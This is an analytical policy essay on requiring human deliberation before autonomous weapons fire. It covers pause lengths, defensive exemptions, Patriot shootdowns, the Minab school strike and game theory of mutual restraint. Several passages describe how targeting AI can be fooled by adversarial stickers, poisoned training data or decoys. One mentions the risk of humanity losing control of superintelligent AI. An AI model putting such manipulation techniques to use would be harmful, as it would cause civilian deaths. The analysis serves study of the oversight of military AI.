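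If targeting software gets the obvious cases right, the mistakes left for a person to catch will mostly be subtle ones, which people often miss when they hurry. Radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second, for example, found 70% of the obvious cancers and 30% of the subtle ones. With unlimited time, they found 98% and 74%.

Americans for Responsible Innovation concedes that five seconds is a lower bound, not the ideal. But it also writes in its paper that an operator cannot process a recommendation and override it in time when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less. A five-second window could fall entirely within such an engagement, which is a reason to doubt that five seconds is enough even as a lower bound.

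Such a short minimum makes sense as a compromise with people who fear being too slow, but the proposal already excludes the defensive systems for which that fear is most justified. For the attacks that remain, a few extra seconds often make little difference. If the targets are guns that stay exposed for ten minutes on average, Congress could quadruple the window to 20 seconds and only one more gun in forty would escape.

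The longer window would be disastrous in an even duel where each side needs 20 seconds on average for a kill. A side that pauses for five seconds wins 39% of the time, and one that pauses for 20 wins 18%. So a single minimum for all attacks will be too short for most or too long for a few. A law with a long default and a shorter minimum for close combat would fit better, though people would then argue about what counts as close combat.

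### The dispute between Michael and Anthropic

The harshest recent criticism of exemptions came from Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering and one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. Michael took charge of the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025 and spent about three months renegotiating the terms on which the military used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic did not want Claude used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

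Michael told Pirate Wires (2026) that he tested the limit on weapons with scenarios. In one, hundreds of drones descend at night on a base full of sleeping troops, and an AI-guided laser could shoot them down faster than any person. In another, a barrage of hypersonic missiles leaves 90 seconds to act. By his account, Anthropic agreed to an exception for the drones, but said only that it might agree to one for the missiles and that he should call each time he needed an exception. He objected that he could not know every exception a department of three million people would need. In a podcast quoted in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said he could not foresee everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. He wanted permission for all lawful uses.

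Anthropic disputes much of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports a similar story from a defence official, in which Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, was asked about a ballistic missile scenario and replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. A spokesperson called that account "patently false" and said Anthropic had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. The company told SecurityWeek that it had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. It said the protections it wanted were narrow and did not affect existing uses. It said it wanted the limit on weapons because today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to run fully autonomous ones.

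The two sides were closer on defence than their quarrel suggests. Michael himself told Pirate Wires that Anthropic was amenable to automation in Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. All of his scenarios are defensive, and a rule that exempted defence would permit the laser on the base without anyone having to ask for permission.

Michael is right that a list of approved cases cannot keep up with new weapons, and waiting for a supplier to answer the telephone would be absurd with missiles in the air. But a legislature can instead write a test that lets a weapon fire on its own if the time to spare is shorter than the required pause for deliberation. If a missile will arrive in 83 seconds and the interceptor needs 30 seconds to reach it, the crew has 53 seconds to spare and can deliberate. The test would also apply to weapons that nobody has invented yet, and a commander's waiver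 could cover cases that it handles badly.

A person may still be able to decide within 90 seconds. Approving 30 interceptions separately, at five seconds each, would take two and a half minutes, but a person could approve the defence against the whole barrage in five seconds and leave the software to sort warheads from decoys and choose the interceptors. Even that would be too slow if the interceptors needed almost all of the 90 seconds to reach their targets. Michael's better point, on the podcast, is that the operator may be unable to tell one object from another by eye. In that case a pause wouldn't help, because the operator would have no independent information to check against the software's.

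Anthropic's objection about reliability is harder to answer with an exemption, because it isn't about time, and using a weapon for defence doesn't make its software more reliable. Older defensive systems such as Aegis and Patriot follow explicit rules that engineers can trace, as Americans for Responsible Innovation notes, while a machine-learning system can fail unpredictably when conditions differ from its training. Michael replies that the risk in space is low, since the system only targets objects coming at it. That is plausible for orbit, where few people could be in the way, but much less so over a busy airport.

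Officials at the Pentagon are under pressure to widen what counts as urgent defence. According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials in a memo dated 5 November 2026 to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers buying and fielding these weapons, not individual shots, and some of the delays were probably unjustifiable. But officials who must report every refusal, and not every hasty approval, have a reason to approve requests.

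### Cases on the boundary

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this boundary in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that a state's ability to protect itself without threatening its neighbours depends on whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones, and whether defending is easier than attacking. States are safest when both are true and in most danger when neither is.

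Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but cannot help to invade the enemy's land. A fixed fortress comes close to this, but few modern weapons do, since a ship can carry even its last-resort anti-missile gun towards another country's coast.

However, a rule that exempts defence requires classifying shots, which is sometimes easier than classifying weapons. Shooting down a missile that is about to hit a ship is defensive even if the ship is taking part in an invasion. Shots that protect people by destroying something other than the incoming weapon are harder to classify.

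| Shot | Who may be at the target | Does a five-second pause matter? |
|---|---|---|
| At an incoming missile | Nobody, if the identification is right | Yes, late in its flight |
| At a launcher, before it fires again | Its crew and anyone nearby | Rarely |
| At enemy guns that have just fired | Their crews and anyone nearby | Rarely |
| From a tank, at whoever fired on it | A soldier, perhaps among civilians | Often |
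| At an air-defence radar | Its crew | Mainly if the radar is guiding a missile |
| At a ship, with a missile built for air defence | The ship's crew | Seldom, unless both sides find each other at once |

Striking a launcher before it fires again can save more lives than any interceptor. But the launcher is on the ground, has a crew, and may be parked beside a school, so it is as hard to judge as any other target. It also seldom requires an instant response. A launcher that fires a rocket every half-second will fire ten more during a five-second pause, but a shell that takes 75 seconds to arrive could not have stopped those ten. The directive's word "intercept" seems to exclude such strikes, with good reason. If destroying a launcher that may fire again counts as defence, the same reasoning could easily extend to a launcher that has not fired at all, and then to the depot that supplies it.

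Counter-battery fire is artillery fire at the enemy's artillery. The guns around Seoul use it to protect the city, but their shells land where people are. A state can let its air defences shoot at incoming shells or rockets automatically and still require an officer to approve the return fire.

The Israeli tank that Kendall described, which automatically aims at whoever fired on it but leaves the trigger to a person, is a harder case because its crew could be killed within seconds. Firing back would be defence in the ordinary sense, yet the target is a person, who may be at the window of an occupied building. Some tanks carry a separate device that shoots down incoming rockets, and a rule could let that device work automatically while still requiring a person to decide whether to fire the gun. If the device stops the rocket, the crew has time to deliberate. Without such a device, the rule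 requires soldiers to accept a risk for the sake of people in the building, and a government should admit this openly.

The two reasons for exempting defence are that it is urgent and that its targets are easy to identify, but usually only the second applies to attacks on air defences. The Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy radars on its own since the early 1990s, and Tan says it was arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition. A military radar gives off a distinctive signal, so it is easier to recognise than a truck. But sending a drone to look for one is an attack that an officer can usually plan. The officer can approve particular radars before launch or, if their positions are unknown, an area with no civilians or civilian radars.

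That changes when a radar is already guiding a missile towards an aircraft. Destroying the radar may save the pilot, who has seconds to act. The directive's wording fits this shot badly because it doesn't intercept anything, but the reasons for the exemption still apply. A drafter could extend the exemption to shots at equipment that is guiding a weapon in flight. The extension would be small, because a guiding radar is already identifiable as part of an attack, unlike a launcher that might fire later.

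Another problem is that some weapons can both intercept and attack. The US Navy's SM-6 missile, for example, can shoot down aircraft and missiles but also hit ships. Americans for Responsible Innovation would exclude defensive "systems", which, read literally, would keep a system excluded whatever its crew fired at. The directive's approach is better here because it ties the exemption to how commanders intend to use the weapon. Software could enforce the distinction between defensive and offensive use by allowing automatic fire only at objects heading for the protected place.

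But software settings are easy to change. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, Tan reports, while the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decided whether to strike. Letting such a weapon strike without an operator's decision may take only a change in policy and a new setting. An exemption based on use therefore depends on accurate records of how people have used the weapon.

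### Whether automated defence makes attack safer

Automatic defences protect a state's forces and give its officers time to deliberate before attacking. Suppose that in the 20-second duel side A's automatic defences stop nine out of ten of B's otherwise fatal shots. With a five-second pause before attacking, A then wins 89% of the time instead of 39%. If B has equally good defences, A wins 49% of the time, because five seconds hardly matter when a kill takes each side more than three minutes on average. Strong defences on both sides would therefore leave a state that requires deliberation before attacks at almost no disadvantage.

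That is encouraging for the requirement, but it has a drawback for peace. In the example with two six-ship fleets that each fire 48 missiles, suppose automation lets each ship in one fleet stop eight missiles instead of six. That fleet then stops all 48 and can attack without losing anything, while the other fleet's losses stay the same. The improvement makes aggression less risky, yet no rule would slow it down because it is purely defensive.

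Jervis argued that Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield, even though anti-aircraft weapons seem defensive because they have to wait for the enemy to come to them. Automation could make such defences more useful to an attacker, because a defence that keeps working against a saturation attack can travel with an advancing army and protect it from the weapons most likely to stop it.

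The worry is greatest with nuclear weapons. A state might have a shield that can stop 20 missiles while its rival has 100. If the rival fires first, 80 get through. If the state fires first and destroys 80 on the ground, its shield can stop the remaining 20. So the shield is worth most to a state that starts the war, and the rival knows this even if the state has no intention of starting one. The rival may respond by building more missiles or by preparing to launch them at the first warning, which would leave its leaders less time to find out whether the warning was false.

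None of this is a good reason to make a crew wait while a missile approaches. Strong defences help an attacker whether or not its officers have to deliberate before attacking, and a state that slowed its own defences would mainly make it safer for rivals to attack. But these concerns do weaken the idea that a state can automate its defences without consequences for anyone else, because a neighbour can see the interceptors but not the rule that makes the state's officers pause before an attack.

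## When the faster side pays for its own errors

Defenders of a deliberation requirement also argue that a faster side may lose its advantage by making more mistakes. Old figures on Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find targets in drone footage with AI, show how that could happen. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. Air Force Times took these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Software has improved a great deal since then, so they are useful mainly as an example.

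To identify 84 objects correctly, the analysts have to look at 100 and get 16 wrong. Software that is right 60% of the time has to look at 140 and gets 56 wrong. It can easily finish sooner than the analysts, but it makes three and a half times as many mistakes. If a mistake wastes only a moment, the unit does better with the software. If every identification, right or wrong, uses up one of 50 drones, the unit hits 30 real targets with the software and 42 with the analysts.

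### Unfamiliar places and deliberate deception

Machine-learning software can fail outside the conditions it was trained for, as Maven did in Ukraine. It had been trained on images of Afghanistan. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that when the US used it to track refugees in Ukraine at the start of the Russian invasion, it was of little use until its training data included satellite images of Ukraine.

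Engineers can fix such a gap once someone notices it, but the software gives no warning and can assign a wrong answer as much confidence as a right one. Since wars often start in places where an army has not fought recently, many of these errors would come in the first days, when the faster side hopes to gain most from its speed.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. A Ukrainian interviewee told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught fewer than half of the targets because of camouflage. Researchers have put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign. An enemy who could tamper with the training data might train the software to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. The operator would see nothing wrong, because the software would be working as trained.

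Predictable reactions are another weakness. Suppose an air-defence battery has 30 interceptors and fires automatically at anything that flies like a ballistic missile. An enemy who knows this can send 30 cheap decoys first and the real missiles afterwards. Pausing for an officer to decide saves interceptors only if the officer can tell a decoy from a missile, and the two may look the same on radar. The officer might still notice that none of the first ten objects carried a warhead, and hold fire.

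Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that people can recognise tricks that software cannot. The tape on the stop sign is obvious to anyone who can see the sign, but an officer who sees only the software's conclusion is much less likely to recognise a trick. People also fall for camouflage and decoys.

### The same fault in every copy

An officer who misjudges a target makes one mistake, but a software fault can repeat in every weapon that runs the same program. If 1,000 officers each judge one target a day and are wrong 1% of the time, independently of one another, they will make about ten mistakes a day and almost never more than 25. Suppose 1,000 drones with identical software also judge one target each a day, and are always right except on one day in a hundred, when the light causes the software to fail. They also average ten mistakes a day, but on the bad day all 1,000 attack the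 wrong thing. Software can therefore carry a greater risk of disaster than people even if it makes fewer mistakes on average.

A person who sees the first drones make mistakes can stop the rest if they attack one after another, but not if they all strike within the same few seconds. A commander could release ten drones, check what they hit and then release the others, but this would warn the enemy. Identical software does have the advantage that a single correction repairs every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its officers one at a time.

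### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains how this happened. He writes that Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and an automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

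Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley's early research suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army advised against using that mode.

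In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to use the system's automatic mode because Iraqi Scud missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents. The Army came out of the war very confident in the system and then reduced its crews' training and experience. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble, but it had no effect.

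Patriot shot down the Tornado after classifying it as a radar-homing missile. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. Afterwards, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was supposed to give people a chance to check the target again.

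Some time later, electromagnetic interference made the system show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer at battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the battalion's batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher ready fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found the F-18 instead and destroyed it. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

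The commanders had created a pause, but the order that ended it also launched the weapon. A deliberation requirement has to separate preparing to fire from deciding to fire, because otherwise an officer can fire without having decided to. A longer pause before that order would have helped only if the director had used the time to question the radar track or check which mode the system was in.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements of ballistic missiles in that war hit friendly aircraft. After the second, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. The units then needed specific permission from the Air Force for every shot, and getting it often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows. In effect this took Patriot "out of the fight", though luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were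 still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. By trusting the fast mode too much, the Army ended up with a delay much longer than five seconds.

### The 2026 Iran campaign and the school at Minab

The war that the US and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows what software-assisted targeting can do in a large campaign. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the two countries hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month, or about 430 a day. If only one strike in a thousand had been a mistake, there would have been 13 mistaken strikes that month.

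American forces relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It then identified the unit best placed to hit each target and suggested routes and munitions, according to a talk by the Pentagon's AI chief described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the system cut planning time from hours or days to minutes.

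On the first day, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians were killed, 120 of them children, though other counts differ slightly. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had found the US responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake. The US had listed the site as a naval facility, but it had since become a school. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and wrote a note that nobody involved in the strike saw, according to a Los Angeles Times account cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

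The Pentagon has not published its findings, so outsiders know about AI's role only from officials who spoke to reporters. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises Bloomberg's account of the internal review, which attributes the strike to flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline mentions only the last of these four causes. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting, the analyst's note was in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it.

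On this evidence, a school was mistaken for a naval base because people had supplied the wrong record, not because the software misidentified it. Some of them assumed that the software would catch such errors. Semafor's sources, who blamed people rather than AI, may have been describing the same events.

The evidence that haste contributed is thinner. *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (The New Arab, 2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The warnings were in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, so if the sources are right, some software flagged the problem and people went ahead anyway. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's probe in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings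 from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them in late November.

A five-second pause would almost certainly not have saved the school. As Semafor points out, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Someone needed to compare a recent satellite image with an older one to see the new walls and separate entrance. If this takes ten minutes per target, a hundred analysts could check 1,000 targets in an hour and 40 minutes, and they could check fixed sites before the war began. Blocking a strike until someone has rechecked an old record would hinder the process more than a five-second pause, but it would create almost no disadvantage in battle.

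Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. Updating the intelligence seems feasible here, because the school could not move and the US and Israel chose when to attack, regardless of how fast Iran could act.

The pace of the strikes didn't settle the war either. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. The campaign is good evidence that striking faster is not enough to win, but it doesn't show that striking more slowly would have worked better. It also provides little evidence about a fight between two fast sides, since Iran was not trying to out-automate the US.

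### How two automated forces could escalate

A mistaken shot can also provoke the enemy's weapons and start the flash war that Foreign Policy describes. Suppose two forces automatically answer every attack with one that is 1.5 times as heavy. The tenth response is about 58 times as heavy as the first attack. If each response takes a second, this happens in ten seconds, before anyone on either side has understood how it began.

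Now suppose one side makes its officers deliberate for a minute before each response. Five of the ten responses are theirs, so the same escalation takes more than five minutes. The officers can also answer with half the force of the attack instead of 1.5 times. The exchange then shrinks by a quarter each round, even though the other side's software hasn't changed. One side's pause slows both sides here, whereas in a duel it only hurts the side that pauses. A unilateral deliberation requirement can therefore reduce the risk of a flash war, provided the opponent's weapons respond to what the other side does. If the opponent means to keep attacking anyway, the pause gives it time to attack without a response.

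Automatic defences mostly don't cause this spiral, because shooting down a missile gives the enemy little new to respond to. But a defence that mistakes a neighbour's crewed aircraft for a missile and shoots it down, as Patriot did with the Tornado, could start one.

In a stock-market crash of the kind Scharre compares this to, American share prices fell steeply within minutes on 6 May 2010, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. During the fall, an exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds, and its price began to recover soon afterwards. So a five-second pause can be enough to break a loop between machines, even if it is too short for a person to understand what is happening. However, the exchange stopped everyone at once, which no single state can do in a war, and strikes cannot be cancelled afterwards, as many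 of the most extreme trades were.

No flash war has happened, so any estimate of its likelihood is a guess. In the best-known near miss, in 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American nuclear attack, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, didn't trust it and reported a malfunction instead. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the system used no AI, but that a future officer in Petrov's position might trust an AI too much to doubt it. Horowitz also sees a benefit in speed, because software that recognises a launch sooner gives leaders more time to think before they respond.

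### How accidents change the willingness to automate

The argument that the slower side loses assumes that some opponent will remove human approval, which depends partly on how much that opponent trusts its software. Horowitz describes three stages of trust in a new technology. At first, people think it works better than it does, so they stop looking for errors. Later, especially after accidents, they trust it less than they should. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance.

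Horowitz writes about nuclear forces, where there is almost no evidence yet, and treats the stages as a simplified model. Patriot fits the first two stages well. The Army trusted the automatic mode too much after 1991, and the Air Force stopped trusting Patriot crews after 2003. An opponent that removes human approval might likewise restore it after a few disasters, but it could win a short war before then.

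Too little trust in new weapons also does harm. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loaders and repeaters that already worked, which probably hurt their army's performance. A government that cites software errors as a reason for human deliberation should therefore keep checking whether those errors still happen.

Horowitz shares Scharre's view that armed forces want weapons they can trust and control. He expects nuclear states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI when they are more confident that they could retaliate after an attack. If conventional forces behave similarly, the opponents most likely to remove human approval are those that fear losing everything in the first hour. Some of these will be poorer states with less reliable software, so the fastest opponent may also be among the most error-prone.

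### When errors are worth the speed

People make terrible mistakes without AI too. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor he had often seen such harm come from false assumptions that nobody challenged. AI that copies current practice could speed up that kind of error. But Lewis thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the results afterwards.

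A force sometimes has to accept the errors. Despite Patriot's failures, Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack of ballistic missiles. An error rate that is intolerable on a quiet day may be acceptable when the alternative is letting most of the missiles through.

A fast side can also waste many shots and still win. In an otherwise even duel where a kill takes 20 seconds on average and one side pauses for five seconds, the faster side has to waste about 31% of its shots before the odds are equal. If a kill takes two seconds on average, it has to waste about 80%. Both figures assume the slower side never wastes a shot.

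The slower side can exploit a mistake only if it acts before the faster side recovers. Suppose the faster side's battery fires at a decoy, gives away its position and needs 30 seconds to move. An opponent that takes 60 seconds to find the battery, deliberate and fire will hit empty ground. The delay meant to prevent errors then also stops the slower side from exploiting the enemy's errors.

This matters less when the mistake does damage without the enemy's help. The Iraqi army did not have to react quickly to benefit from the loss of the F-18, because the US Air Force itself took Patriot out of action.

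### When a delay pays for itself

As in the comparison of defence and attack, a delay is worthwhile if the harm it prevents by catching errors exceeds the losses it causes. Both grow as the delay lengthens, but at different rates. An officer catches few mistakes in the first few seconds. After a minute or so, the officer has probably caught most of the visible ones, while targets continue to escape.

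All the numbers in the table are invented. Software recommends 1,000 strikes on mobile guns and is right about 950 of them. Each of the 50 mistakes would kill ten civilians. The guns stay exposed for ten minutes on average, and each one that escapes because of the pause kills three people before someone finds it again. Officers never reject a strike on a real gun.

| Pause | Mistakes caught | Civilians saved | Guns that escape | People killed by those guns | Net lives saved |
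|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5% | 25 | 8 | 24 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 50% | 250 | 46 | 139 | 111 |
| 60 seconds | 60% | 300 | 90 | 271 | 29 |
| 5 minutes | 80% | 400 | 374 | 1,121 | −721 |

Here the five-second pause is nearly pointless, the 30-second pause is the best of the four, and the five-minute pause is disastrous. The best length would change with other numbers. Even the longest pause would miss a mistake like the one at Minab if the officer only looked at the same record for longer.

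The result also depends on how accurate the software is. If it were wrong about fewer than 2.8% of the targets instead of 5%, the 30-second pause would cause more deaths than it prevented. A government might then reasonably shorten the pause, but the enemy might later find a new form of camouflage that raises the error rate to 10%. To know whether the error rate is above 2.8%, the government has to investigate what its strikes hit, as Lewis recommends.

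Finally, the table weights every life equally, which governments at war rarely do. If the escaped guns kill the state's own soldiers, and the government weights their lives twice as heavily as those of foreign civilians, the 30-second pause fails the test, with a weighted loss of 278 against a gain of 250. A pause can therefore save lives overall and still be hard to defend at home, because voters know which soldiers died but can't identify the civilians who survived.

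## When opponents have reason to keep the same limit

A pause harms a state much less if its enemy pauses too. If both sides pause in an otherwise even duel, each still wins half the time. Mutual restraint means that two or more opponents each keep a limit because the others keep it. No court can enforce the limit in wartime, so each opponent has to judge that keeping it is better for itself than breaking it.

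### Two games with the same choices

Suppose two rivals, A and B, each decide whether to keep human approval or remove it. Game theorists write T (the "temptation") for A's payoff if only A removes it, R if both keep it, P if both remove it, and S if only A keeps it. As an invented example, let T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, with the same payoffs for B when the roles are reversed.

A then does better by removing approval whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B keeps it and 2 instead of 0 if B removes it. The same is true for B, so both remove it and get 2, although both would have got 3 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Heins would rather nobody paused than only the US, which means that P is greater than S. Scharre would rather everyone paused than nobody, which means that R is greater than P. Both conditions hold here, but they also hold in a second game that can end much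 better.

The difference comes from accidents, which the numbers so far don't include. Let *c* be the expected harm from accidents to a side that removes approval, calculated as their probability times the harm they do. For example, a 10% chance of a disaster with a harm of 15 makes *c* 1.5. The table subtracts *c* whenever A removes approval.

| What the two sides do | A's payoff without accidents | If accidents cost 1.5 | If accidents cost 2.5 |
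|---|---|---|---|
| A removes approval, B keeps it (T) | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Both keep it (R) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both remove it (P) | 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A keeps it, B removes it (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the loss from accidents, *c*, is 1.5, A prefers to keep approval if B keeps it and to remove it if B removes it. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. When *c* is 2.5, A keeps approval whatever B does, so it needs no agreement. With these payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is below 1 and a stag hunt if it is between 1 and 2.

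In the stag hunt, A should keep approval if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above 2 − *c*. That threshold is 50% when *c* is 1.5 and 90% when *c* is 1.1, so safer software makes mutual restraint fragile well before it turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. If being the only side to pause meant losing the war, and scored −10 instead of 0, A would have to be more than 95% sure that B would keep approval, even with *c* at 1.5.

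The danger of a flash war does less to encourage restraint than one might expect. It takes two automated forces to start one, so the danger mainly lowers P, the payoff when both sides automate. If *c* is 0.5 and a flash war adds an expected loss of 2, P drops to −0.5 while T, the payoff for automating alone, is still 3.5. A's best outcome would then be to automate alone, and A would hold back only if B had already automated. This is the game of chicken, in which each side gains by automating first and leaving the other to decide whether to risk a flash war.

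Governments act on how serious they believe the risk of accidents is, and armed forces may rate it low. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* points out that accidents outside combat killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, and that this was not unusual. Under time pressure, managers of the V-22 aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, and that hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, add that people who believe AI has superhuman precision may overlook its dangers, though they expect beliefs to become more realistic as armies use it.

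Even a risk that everyone acknowledges may not persuade opponents to keep the same limit. The race to build AI far more capable than people is a parallel case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that the US and China both have a vital interest in avoiding this race, because humanity could lose control of the AI. But they also quote a warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

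### Why repetition helps

Rivals usually face this choice more than once, so B can respond if A cheats. Suppose B responds by permanently removing human approval. If A keeps the limit, it gets R in every period. If A cheats, it gets T for *k* periods, until B notices and responds, and P from then on. A period is how long each side is stuck with its choice, perhaps a year in peacetime or a battle in war.

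Let δ (delta) be the weight that A gives to the next period compared with this one. It is close to 1 for a patient government that expects the rivalry to continue, and close to 0 for one that expects to be defeated or out of office. Cheating gains A the difference T − R for *k* periods and loses it R − P in every later one. When A adds these up with their weights, it finds that restraint pays if:

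δ^*k* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 2, the right-hand side is one half. The table shows how large δ must then be, and how a small loss from accidents changes that minimum.

| Periods before B responds (*k*) | Smallest δ without accidents | Smallest δ if accidents cost 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

An accident cost of 0.5 is too small to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but it makes restraint easier to sustain by making cheating less attractive. A slow response to cheating makes restraint harder to sustain. Removing human approval can be a software change that nobody outside the army sees, so the delay *k* may be long unless rivals can detect the change.

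B may also see cheating where there was none. The political scientist James Morrow, in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), calls this "noise". Soldiers sometimes create it by breaking rules against orders, because the enemy can't tell whether their government wanted them to. A state that responds to every suspicious incident may start an escalation that neither side wants, while one that responds to none gives its enemy little reason to control its troops. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions, the enemy could mistake the malfunction for a change of policy.

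Permanent punishment works poorly when there are false alarms. If a false alarm occurs in one period in 20, restraint lasts only 20 periods on average. A shorter punishment can still deter cheating. With the same payoffs and δ at 0.9, a side that cheats for one period gains 1. It loses only 0.9 if B responds by removing approval for one period, but 1.71 if B removes it for two, which is enough to deter it. B could therefore threaten to suspend its rule for a limited time and then restore it.

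### What one state's rule can do

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a unilateral rule by state A requiring human approval doesn't restrain state B, which removes approval whatever A does. In a stag hunt, the rule can be enough to persuade B to keep human approval, because B will keep it if it believes A will. A published rule with training and equipment built around it is better evidence of A's commitment than a speech.

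A promise to keep a limit may be more credible from some governments than from others. Morrow's *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) finds that democracies that ratify a treaty on the conduct of war are more likely to comply with it, but that ratification makes no difference to how non-democracies behave. If the same is true of national rules, rivals could infer something about a democracy's intentions from its deliberation requirement, but very little from an autocracy's.

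One state's restraint can also start a wider agreement. In 1972 the US renounced the use of the environment as a weapon, and an international convention against it followed in 1977. In 2022 the US pledged to stop destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles and said it wanted to establish a norm. By Scharre and Lamberth's account, neither step required the US to give up much, because the first mostly concerned future technology and the second covered tests rather than the missiles themselves. Giving up seconds in combat is a larger sacrifice, so these cases are weak evidence about whether an opponent would do the same.

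A state can limit that sacrifice by making its rule lapse if an opponent does not follow it. When Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas, they declared that it would no longer bind them if an enemy broke it. A 1936 naval treaty had an "escalator clause" that raised the permitted size of fleets if Japan refused to sign.

The threat to let a rule lapse matters because a state that refuses to retaliate can't enforce the rule. In one version of Morrow's model, one side gains by breaking a rule, while the other would rather not break it even in response. An agreement between them is unlikely to hold. A state that keeps human approval purely on principle is in the second side's position. It may still be right to keep it, but its enemy can remove human approval without fear that the state will do the same. A rule that lapses if the enemy breaks it gives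 the enemy a reason to keep its own limit, but it also makes the care the state takes with other people's lives depend on what the enemy does.

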